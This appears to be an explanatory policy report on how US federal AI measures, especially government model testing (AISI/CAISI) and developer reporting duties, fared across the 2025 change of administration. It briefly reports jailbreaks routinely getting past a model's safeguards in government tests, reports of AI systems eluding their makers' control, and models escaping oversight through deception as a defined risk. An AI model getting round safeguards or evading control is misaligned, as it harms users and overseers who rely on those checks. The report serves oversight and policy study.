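# Which US AI policies survived the 2025 change of administration, and what their survival shows

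## The two administrations' AI orders and how survival is judged

Between 2023 and 2026, two US presidents set federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) largely through their own directives. Joe Biden, a Democrat, signed a long executive order on AI in October 2023 and a memorandum on AI in national security a year later. Donald Trump, his Republican successor, revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and replaced the memorandum in June 2026. Some measures begun under Biden's directives outlasted the change of government, some ended, and others ended but later returned. A measure that two administrations with opposed views both chose to keep may be robust, meaning worth having under widely different assumptions, in this case political ones. How strongly a measure's survival suggests robustness depends on exactly what survived and whether anyone decided to keep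 it.

### The directives, 2023 to 2026

Biden's Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110) of 30 October 2023, with the title *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), touched nearly every part of the federal government. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, divide it into eight policy areas:

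- safety and security
- innovation and competition
- support for workers
- AI bias and civil rights
- consumer protection
- privacy
- the government's own use of AI
- international leadership

Harris and Jaikaran, analysts at the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, found that the order assigned over 100 specific actions to more than 50 federal bodies. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 150 requirements. The two figures are compatible because the Stanford team logged requirements line by line, including 42 that had no deadline. Most of the tasks, such as writing guidelines, running studies, setting up task forces and proposing rules, fell to officials rather than companies. About two thirds were in the parts on safety, innovation and government use. The most common topic was hiring AI specialists into government, with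 21 requirements.

Nearly all the deadlines (94%) fell within a year. In November 2023, Stanford HAI suggested that they might be so short because agencies were already working on many of the tasks, or because the White House wanted the tasks finished before Biden's term ended, since a new president could revoke the order. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

One of the 150 tasks was to write a separate memorandum for the military and the intelligence agencies, which EO 14110 covered only in part. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024 as National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with safeguards, and to build up international rules for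 the technology.

Trump revoked EO 14110 in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), along with 77 other Biden directives. The AI order is item 59 on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump cited diversity programmes, the border and climate rules as reasons, but nothing about AI. The revocation was therefore not a judgement on any individual requirement among the order's 150, which were sorted afterwards.

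NSM-25 was not on the list, but Trump gave his national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. In March 2025 he signed a second list, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. NSM-25 survived both and stayed in force for sixteen months after the inauguration.

Trump's own AI policy began on 23 January 2025 with Executive Order (EO) 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which takes up just over a page of the Federal Register. Trump made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", told his advisers to write an action plan within 180 days, and ordered a review of everything agencies had done under EO 14110.

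The plan, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan), came out on 23 July 2025, exactly six months after the order. According to the law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), it contains more than 90 federal actions under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. These actions are recommendations to agencies and are not binding by themselves.

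On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to the AI models with the strongest hacking abilities. Three days later he signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which rescinded and replaced NSM-25.

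### What revoking an order does

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to executive branch officials. It has legal force only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president power over the matter. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that a later president can generally revoke or change any earlier order he disagrees with, and that memoranda differ from orders in little more than their title. Trump therefore needed nobody's consent to end EO 14110, and could have ended the memorandum NSM-25 the same way on the same day.

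Revoking an order ends its instructions but does not undo what officials did while it was in force. A report stays published, an office keeps its staff and budget, and a regulation still binds the companies it covers until someone with the authority to end each one does so.

How hard a policy is to undo depends on its legal form, as the Congressional Research Service's *With the Stroke of a Pen* (2016) explains. Guidance documents and policy statements lack the force of law, and an agency head can withdraw them quickly. Repealing a regulation takes longer. The agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments (generally for 30 days or more) and give a reasoned explanation, and anyone the repeal harms can then challenge it in court. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, also from the Congressional Research Service, explains that courts have typically required the same procedure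 for suspending a published rule's effective date, so an agency cannot easily avoid it by postponing the rule instead. Only Congress can repeal a statute.

The first legal commentary on the revocation was therefore tentative. In *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, judged that agencies had essentially finished the tasks in EO 14110 before Biden left office, so the repeal alone changed little. A law firm writing in the National Law Review, in *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025), could not say whether the revocation affected regulations that drew on the order, such as a health department rule on the transparency of algorithms in medical software. Another firm, Wiley, noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that two orders Biden had signed in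 January 2025, one on AI data centres and one on cybersecurity, were still in force.

The review in EO 14179 was supposed to settle such questions. Trump assigned it to his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser. They were to start at once, working with the heads of the relevant agencies, and review all the "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that stemmed from EO 14110. If they found an action that was inconsistent with the policy of AI dominance or might stand in its way, the agency concerned had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose to. If that would take time, as with a regulation, the agency had to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed in the meantime. Without waiting for the review, Trump gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18, two memoranda on how civilian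 agencies use and buy AI.

The order sets a 180-day deadline for the action plan but no end date for the review, although CFR called it a 180-day review. Trump also did not require the reviewers to publish their findings. There is no public list of what they examined and approved, so outsiders have to infer their judgements from what agencies did afterwards. A measure left unchanged may never have been reviewed, so its survival doesn't necessarily show that the reviewers approved it.

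CFR saw three options for the administration. It might keep the Biden measures that supported American leadership and cut the parts it thought burdensome. CFR thought NSM-25 was a good candidate for this approach. It might instead repeal all the important measures and start over, or repeal them without replacing them.

### Two views of what AI policy is for

Biden argued in EO 14110 that getting the benefits of AI "requires mitigating its substantial risks". In the opening section he listed fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. The order's eight principles follow from this argument. Under them, developers and agencies should test systems before use and monitor them afterwards, and people who build or deploy AI should answer for discrimination, because Americans will not otherwise trust the technology. Biden wanted the United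 States to lead the world in AI, but he counted safeguards as part of leading, alongside the technology.

Trump's case starts from competition. The introduction to the Action Plan describes a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI industry sets the world's standards and gains the economic and military benefits. *Noteworthy* (2025), by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, reproduces the introduction with comments. On that view, the worst thing a government can do is slow its own country down. Trump wrote in EO 14179 that American success came from free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit, and that existing AI policies were barriers to it. He also wanted AI systems free of ideological bias, by which he meant much of what Biden's order had promoted as equity.

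According to the Action Plan, EO 14110 "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", so the objection was at least as much to where the order was heading as to what it already required. Trump was blunter in a further order in December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he called EO 14110 his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

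The two administrations directly disagree on civil rights. Biden cited three earlier steps as foundations for that principle, including a February 2023 order on racial equity and the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Trump revoked the racial equity order in the same list as EO 14110. In the Action Plan, his advisers recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

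On other points, the two administrations were closer than their rhetoric suggests. In NSM-25, Biden warned that the United States could lose ground to its competitors if it did not act fast enough, and he told his staff to speed up permits for AI infrastructure. The introduction to Trump's Action Plan says the government must stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing American AI and must monitor for "emerging and unforeseen risks". The plan also recommends research into how AI models work internally, because developers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer. Both administrations wanted to win and thought AI could be dangerous. Roughly, they differed over whether it was worse to deploy a harmful system too soon or to hold up a useful one.

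### The handover as a natural experiment

In an ordinary experiment, a researcher changes one condition and holds the others constant. Nobody can do this to a national government. The nearest substitute is a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researcher's control changes one condition. The researcher then compares conditions before and after the event, or compares those it affected with those it did not. For example, if one state raises its minimum wage and the state next door does not, economists can compare employment on either side of the border.

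The handover of January 2025 loosely resembles an experiment. Apart from the directives Trump revoked on the first day, the text of the Biden-era measures was the same on 21 January as on the 19th, but different officials now decided whether to keep them, and by a different standard. The new officials had no stake in their predecessors' work, openly disagreed with its premises, and within three days had orders to look for parts of it to end. If a measure survived under these conditions, its value plausibly does not depend on Biden's view of AI. The comparison is limited because much else changed in the same months and some measures were legally much easier to end than others.

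### Grading survival

The comparison takes in seven groups of measures:

- government testing of advanced AI models
- companies' duties to report on their models, and government review before release
- the national security memorandum
- the rules for civilian agencies' use of AI, with their protections against discrimination
- the screening of orders for synthetic DNA
- public computing, data-centre sites and AI staff
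- controls on chip exports, cloud customers and the theft of models

The seven groups deliberately include policies that clearly did not survive. One is the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 Biden rule on worldwide access to advanced chips, which the Trump administration rescinded within months. A list of survivors alone could not show whether they differed from the policies that were dropped. The seven are not a random sample of EO 14110's 150 requirements, so counting how many survived would mean little, and the useful evidence comes from comparing them.

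Each measure gets one of four grades:

- Kept: the measure is still in force as it was.
- Recast: the same function continues under a new name, scope or stated reason.
- Dropped: the measure has ended.
- Returned: the measure ended, and the government later created it again.

Almost any new policy can be described as a version of an old one, so a measure counts as "recast" only if officials still do the same job on the same kind of object, even under a new title or justification. If the job has changed, the old measure counts as "dropped", however familiar its replacement looks. A measure counts as "returned" only if there was a period when nobody in government had the task. The grades apply to individual measures because measures in the same group can have different fates.

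A measure's grade can also depend on whether it is judged on paper, by whether it survives in an official text, or in practice, by whether it still has the staff, money and activity to work. This gap already existed under Biden. In *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, the Stanford institute compared the Biden White House's announcements with public evidence. It could confirm 49 (71%) of the 69 requirements that were due within 180 days and that the White House had declared complete. At the 90-day mark, it had confirmed 11 of 21. Agencies do some of this work out of public view, so unconfirmed requirements may still have been met, but the figures are a reason not to treat an official text as proof of activity. NSM-25 remained in force after January 2025, but that does not establish that anyone was carrying it out.

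This report judges survival at two dates, July 2025 and December 2026. In July 2025 the Action Plan set out the new administration's aims in full for the first time. A measure still in place then had lasted only six months, and for part of that time the White House may not have got round to it. The second date takes in the directives of June 2026, by which time Trump had written in EO 14409 that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". Several verdicts differ between the two dates. NSM-25 is the clearest case. It counts as kept in July 2025, but it was gone by December 2026, so its grade at that date depends on how much of it Trump carried over into its replacement.

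The AI Safety Institute (AISI), an office within NIST, is a small example of how the grading works. In NSM-25, Biden made it the government's main point of contact for companies that volunteer their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) for safety testing. CFR noted at the time that EO 14179 left the institute's future open. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name.

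On paper, CAISI was recast in July 2025, with the same task, a new name and a wider scope. NSM-25 was still in force, so the office's testing assignment stood. The Action Plan, whose text is in the policy database AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gave it further work, such as checking Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Grading the office in practice requires evidence of how many people worked there, on what budget, and which models they tested. The paper grade has to be worked out again for December 2026, because the assignment in NSM-25 lapsed with the memorandum and the office's mandate must rest on something else.

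## Government testing of advanced AI models

By December 2026, the federal office that tests advanced AI models had operated under two presidents and three names. The Commerce Department set it up as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) soon after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Congress never wrote it into law, so in 2025 the new Commerce secretary could have closed it without a vote or a public comment period. Because it was one of the easier Biden measures to end, its survival is some evidence that the new administration saw value in keeping it.

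### How a pre-deployment test works

In a pre-deployment test, a developer lets outside testers use a new model for a limited time before the public gets it. The testers check whether the model can help with dangerous work, such as hacking or making a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards stop people from getting that help. They tell the developer what they found so it can fix problems before release. AISI had no power to demand access, so it had to negotiate with developers.

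In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement with the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls these "first-of-their-kind agreements" between the government and the industry. According to the American National Standards Institute's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), AISI would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with the companies on research into how to evaluate models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company could release a model whatever the testers found.

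One of the first models to go through the process was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the test, which AISI ran jointly with its British counterpart. The two institutes tested the model separately in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. They used four methods:

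- They asked the model questions with known answers, and usually had another model grade its replies.
- They ran it as an agent, which means they gave it a task and some software tools and let it work step by step until it succeeded or ran out of steps.
- They had a scientific expert watch it work and probe its limits.
- They had machine-learning experts try to write "jailbreaks", inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse.

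A score means little on its own, so the testers compared the model with three already available: its predecessor and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. The comparison suggests how much a release would add to what people could already do.

| Test | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% solved | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level hacking challenges | UK | 36% solved | 29% |
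| Improving other AI models (100% = the best that humans achieved) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% solved | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% solved | 35% |

In the American hacking tests, the model solved 13 of 40 challenges, against 14 for a comparison model, and NIST warned that small differences may fall within the margin of error. In biology, where only the American results are public, the model did about as well as the others on multiple-choice research questions and mostly well below human experts. When AISI gave it specialist biology software, its scores rose and sometimes beat the experts' scores, so testing the model alone would have understated what a user with the right tools could do.

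Publicly available jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most of AISI's attempts, and the British testers also got past them routinely. NIST added that researchers had found the same weakness in other companies' systems. It called the results preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources. Anthropic had all these findings before the release. NIST's report came out four weeks after the release and contains no pass mark and no opinion on whether Anthropic should have released the model.

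### The testing orders in NSM-25

Two days after that release, Biden signed NSM-25. Section 3.3 made testing a permanent government function and divided it into classified and unclassified work. AISI would lead the unclassified tests, which would cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", meaning a model's ability to act harmfully by itself. "As appropriate", they would also cover discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. Within 180 days, AISI was to try to test at least two frontier models before their release.

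Biden also told AISI to write guidance for developers on measuring and managing risks, including the use of models to harass or impersonate people. AISI had to tell a developer if the government concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, and it had to report its findings to the president at least once a year. Agencies that wanted to use an AI system for national security work, not AISI, remained responsible for judging whether it was fit for that work.

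Biden assigned classified tests to agencies that already held the relevant secrets, because a tester has to know the classified answer to judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct. He put the Energy Department in charge of nuclear and radiological tests. He told the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of government networks, to develop a way to run rapid classified tests of models' hacking abilities. He gave both agencies 120 days. The Energy Department then had to evaluate a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, including, where appropriate, after extra training designed to draw out hidden abilities. Classified testing for chemical and biological weapons was at an earlier stage, and Biden asked only for a roadmap and a pilot project.

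Under this system, every agency that tested an AI model had to send AISI the results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information.

Nearly all the deadlines fell after Biden left office. The 120-day deadline for the NSA and the Department of Energy was 21 February 2025, and AISI's 180-day deadline for testing two models was 22 April. AISI's first report to the president was due on 21 July, two days before Trump's advisers published the Action Plan. The new administration therefore inherited a testing programme that consisted mostly of instructions agencies had not finished carrying out.

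### From AISI to CAISI

In early 2025 AISI's future was unclear because the administration was reviewing NSM-25 and the work agencies had done under EO 14110. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in effect, but either side could have let them lapse.

In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and rewrote its mission. SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, reported that the centre would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. Biden had used almost the same words to describe AISI in NSM-25.

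The centre's mission statement is still on its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which carries the office's third name. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that Trump ordered the executive branch in 2026 to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's page now has "SI" where the 2025 text had "AI". The table compares the statement with AISI's duties under section 3.3 of NSM-25.

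| Task | AISI, October 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main government contact for developers | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Voluntary, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes, as "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
| Tests for harmful autonomous behaviour | Yes | Not listed for American models | No longer named |
| Tests for discrimination, privacy and free expression | "As appropriate" | No | Dropped |
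| Guidance on harassment and impersonation | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Evaluating rival countries' models for capability, backdoors and foreign influence | No | Yes | Added |
| Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology | No | Yes | Added |

The Commerce Department kept the tests for weapons and hacking and dropped those for social harms. Its new mandate for CAISI overlapped for a year with Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, which remained in force until June 2026. CAISI could leave out the discrimination tests without violating the memorandum, because Biden had asked for them only "as appropriate".

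It is less clear whether the autonomy tests survived. The statement gives cyber, biological and chemical risks as examples, so CAISI may still test for others. It also mentions "covert, malicious behavior", but only in the systems of America's adversaries. Leaving out American systems looks like a gap after the events of 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control as alarming. After those reports, in September, Trump asked the leading companies to do "tremendous self-policing".

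The new administration then endorsed the testing itself in the Action Plan. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, singled out the plan's acknowledgement that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Trump's advisers recommended that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for these risks, with agencies that had relevant expertise. They also wanted CAISI to help develop the wider field of AI evaluation, whose methods are still immature, and to examine Chinese models. Bullock welcomed the recommendations but thought their value would depend on how agencies carried them out.

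### CAISI's record in 2025 and 2026

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements with CAISI, and that CAISI had renegotiated its two older agreements with developers to reflect the Action Plan and the instructions of the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Biden had asked in NSM-25 for two assessments in the first six months. Outsiders cannot judge how thorough CAISI's assessments were, because it has published only a few of the results.

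In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support AI evaluations for the General Services Administration, the government's main buying agency, which runs a platform where other agencies try out and adopt AI tools. NIST lists the British institute and OpenMined, a non-profit, among CAISI's other partners.

Much of CAISI's published work on particular models concerns Chinese ones. It reported on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and in April 2026 it evaluated the company's V4 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The model is open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run it. CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July.

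CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. It seemed harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI noted that this matters less because someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can get around its safeguards.

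CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers much the same subjects as the 2024 test of Claude: hacking, biology and safeguards. But CAISI did not need an agreement with Z.ai, and it tested the model after its release, so the findings could not have delayed the launch. The assessment also has a different purpose, to tell Americans how far behind China is and whether Chinese models are safe to use. CAISI plots the leading models of both countries over time on a single scale, where a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task.

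CAISI's public reports on AI models were interrupted in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause them while agencies carried out EO 14409. Testing continued privately. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter, which his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), arguing that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses against using unsafe Chinese models.

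The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared more than five weeks after the reported order, so the pause was not total. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, or made a single exception. By November, ABC News was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and the centre's web page still featured the GLM-5.2 evaluation.

CAISI is also short of money and leaders. ABC News calls it "tiny" and reports that it has lost staff and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to apply for federal jobs or come as guest researchers to help deliver the Action Plan.

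In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Collins (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He still held both jobs in November.

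### The shift towards the security agencies and the White House

Under Biden, the NSA was already responsible for classified hacking tests, and NSM-25 required it to send the results to AISI. In June 2026, Trump issued EO 14409, which sets up the voluntary review of models before release and directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director now decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered" and when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The officials designing the process must consult NIST, but CAISI has no vote.

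Tillipman thinks this was a mistake. CAISI, a civilian office, already had testing experience and agreements with the main developers, but Trump gave the decisive power to the NSA, which will use a secret threshold that companies and courts cannot easily challenge. She proposes that CAISI set public standards, accredited outside assessors do some of the testing, and the NSA supply the classified details in a confidential annex. She accepts that hacking is the NSA's speciality and that some secrecy is necessary, because developers could train their models to pass a test they had seen. Budd also wanted the two agencies to work together, though he did not object to the NSA's new role.

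The transfer is only partial. The classified process covers hacking, so it does not formally affect CAISI's work on biological and chemical risks. CAISI also keeps its agreements with the five developers, and its mission still includes unclassified cyber tests.

Control over CAISI has been moving to the White House. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites a report by the news site The Information. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former officials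 told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried in November, that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics of the arrangement fear that political staff could change or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others expect it to bring the centre more influence and perhaps a larger budget. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but so few reports come out that outsiders would find it hard to tell if someone had.

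### Research on why models fail

A test can show that a model misbehaves without showing why. In section 3.3(h) of NSM-25, Biden told eight departments and agencies to prioritize research on that problem, including interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) and robustness (a system's ability to keep working properly under attack or in unfamiliar conditions). The same passage covered ways to protect civil liberties and label AI-generated images and video.

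Trump's advisers kept the technical part in the Action Plan. They recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, and that the government's next AI research plan give these subjects high priority. They also proposed a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. Their reason was narrower than Biden's. Bullock notes that they stressed the need for the military and the intelligence agencies to understand the systems they use. Trump returned to the subject in section 5(d) of NSPM-11, the memorandum that replaced NSM-25. These texts show that the topic remained a priority, but not how much money or work followed.

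### The grades

| Measure | July 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The testing office | Recast | Recast |
| Voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Kept | Recast |
| The NSA's classified cyber tests | Kept | Recast |
| Tests for discrimination and other social harms | Dropped from CAISI's mission, though NSM-25 still allowed them | Dropped |
| Research on interpretability and robustness | Kept | Recast |

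These grades reflect the policies' formal status rather than how they worked in practice. Three grades changed from "kept" to "recast" because NSM-25 ended in June 2026, after which the same work continued under new directives, renegotiated agreements or both. In practice, the voluntary tests were arguably in better shape in 2026 than at any time under Biden, judging by the number of companies and assessments, but the office was weaker in leadership, independence and openness.

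The testing office's survival was also deliberate, since Lutnick's department renamed it, rewrote its mission and renegotiated its agreements. Keeping the tests required little sacrifice from an administration that wanted to avoid burdening the industry, because they cost about $10 million a year and cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

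## Reporting duties and government review before release

AISI and its successor, CAISI, could test a model only if the developer agreed, but EO 14110 required developers to tell the government about the most powerful models they were training. Trump ended that requirement when he revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026, after Anthropic built a model with unusual hacking abilities, he set up a voluntary review of such models before release. Ten days later, his Commerce Department issued an order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market for nearly three weeks.

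### The 2023 duty to report

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that helps the president make sure industry can meet the country's defence needs. The terms are in section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Within 90 days, the Commerce secretary had to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intention to. Each company had to report:

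- its training plans, and how it protected training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, with which anyone who has enough computing power can run a copy), and how it guarded them
- the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what it had done in response

Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power, even if they did not build models.

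Biden defined a dual-use foundation model as a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His examples were models that help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automate powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

In practice the duty depended on computation, which a company can estimate before training, unlike a model's abilities. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the main threshold was 10²⁶ operations (roughly, additions and multiplications) during training. For a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. A computing cluster was covered if its machines were in one data centre, had fast connections, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second.

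Suppose a developer trains a model on 25,000 chips that each sustain 4×10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they reach the model reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. A biological model trained on the same chips would cross its threshold in under three hours. Chips usually run well below their theoretical maximum during training. If the maximum for these chips is 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster's maximum is 2.5×10¹⁹, a quarter of the reporting level for clusters. The developer would have to report the model but not the cluster.

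The duty was only to report. Biden gave Commerce no power in this section to stop a training run or delay a release.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to likely developers on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. On 11 September, it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024) and gave the public a month to comment.

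Under the proposal, a company would email a notice to BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months of the notice's due date. BIS would then send detailed questions. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

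BIS kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and left biological models to a separate survey. For computing clusters, it raised the required connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and no longer required the machines to be in one place. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that 10²⁶ operations was more computation than "all or virtually all models in use" had needed.

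AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024. Two months later, Trump revoked the Biden order that required Commerce to write it. Commerce could still have sent out another survey, because an older order had delegated the Defense Production Act's survey powers to it. There is no public sign that it did, or that it formally withdrew the proposal.

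### The case against the duty

Critics doubted that the Act authorised so much. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, contrasted the Act's purpose of national defence with the social harms that had motivated Biden's order, such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs.

In its proposal, BIS noted that the Act defines "national defense" to include critical infrastructure and homeland security, and lets the president demand information for studies of the industries that support them. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software were already using AI, so the government needed to know whether American companies could supply advanced models, whether those models were reliable and secure, and what an enemy could do with them.

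The reply answers much of the objection, because the reports did not ask about discrimination or jobs. It is less convincing for some of the safety tests. For example, companies would have had to report whether a model could copy itself, even if they had no plan to sell it to the military. BIS also planned to collect reports indefinitely, which looks more like supervision than an industry study. Trump revoked the order before there was a final rule to challenge in court.

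The burden was small by BIS's own estimate of 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The risk of a leak was arguably a bigger drawback. BIS would have held records of what each leading developer planned to train, where its computers were and how it protected its weights. BIS called this information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it, and the Act generally bars officials from disclosing it.

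Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to computing thresholds. Computation measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. A large model may be harmless, and as training methods improve, a dangerous one may need fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Biden had partly anticipated this by setting a lower threshold for biology and telling Commerce to update the figures regularly. The threshold also had a practical advantage, since a company could tell months ahead whether it would have to report, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists.

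### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected users. In one test, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. Organizations often take days or weeks to install a fix after a flaw becomes public, so attacks written that quickly could reach many unprotected machines.

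The White House began drafting an order, but Trump shelved a version on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). That draft would have asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. EO 14409, which Trump signed twelve days later, shortened the period to 30 days, but Arnold & Porter found that it kept the core of the draft, including the classified review. A commentator in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, concluded that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had won a delay but ultimately lost when "practically the same document was signed anyway".

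In section 3 of the White House text, Trump gave officials 60 days to set up the review. Besides the classified hacking test that determines which models are "covered", they had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer could:

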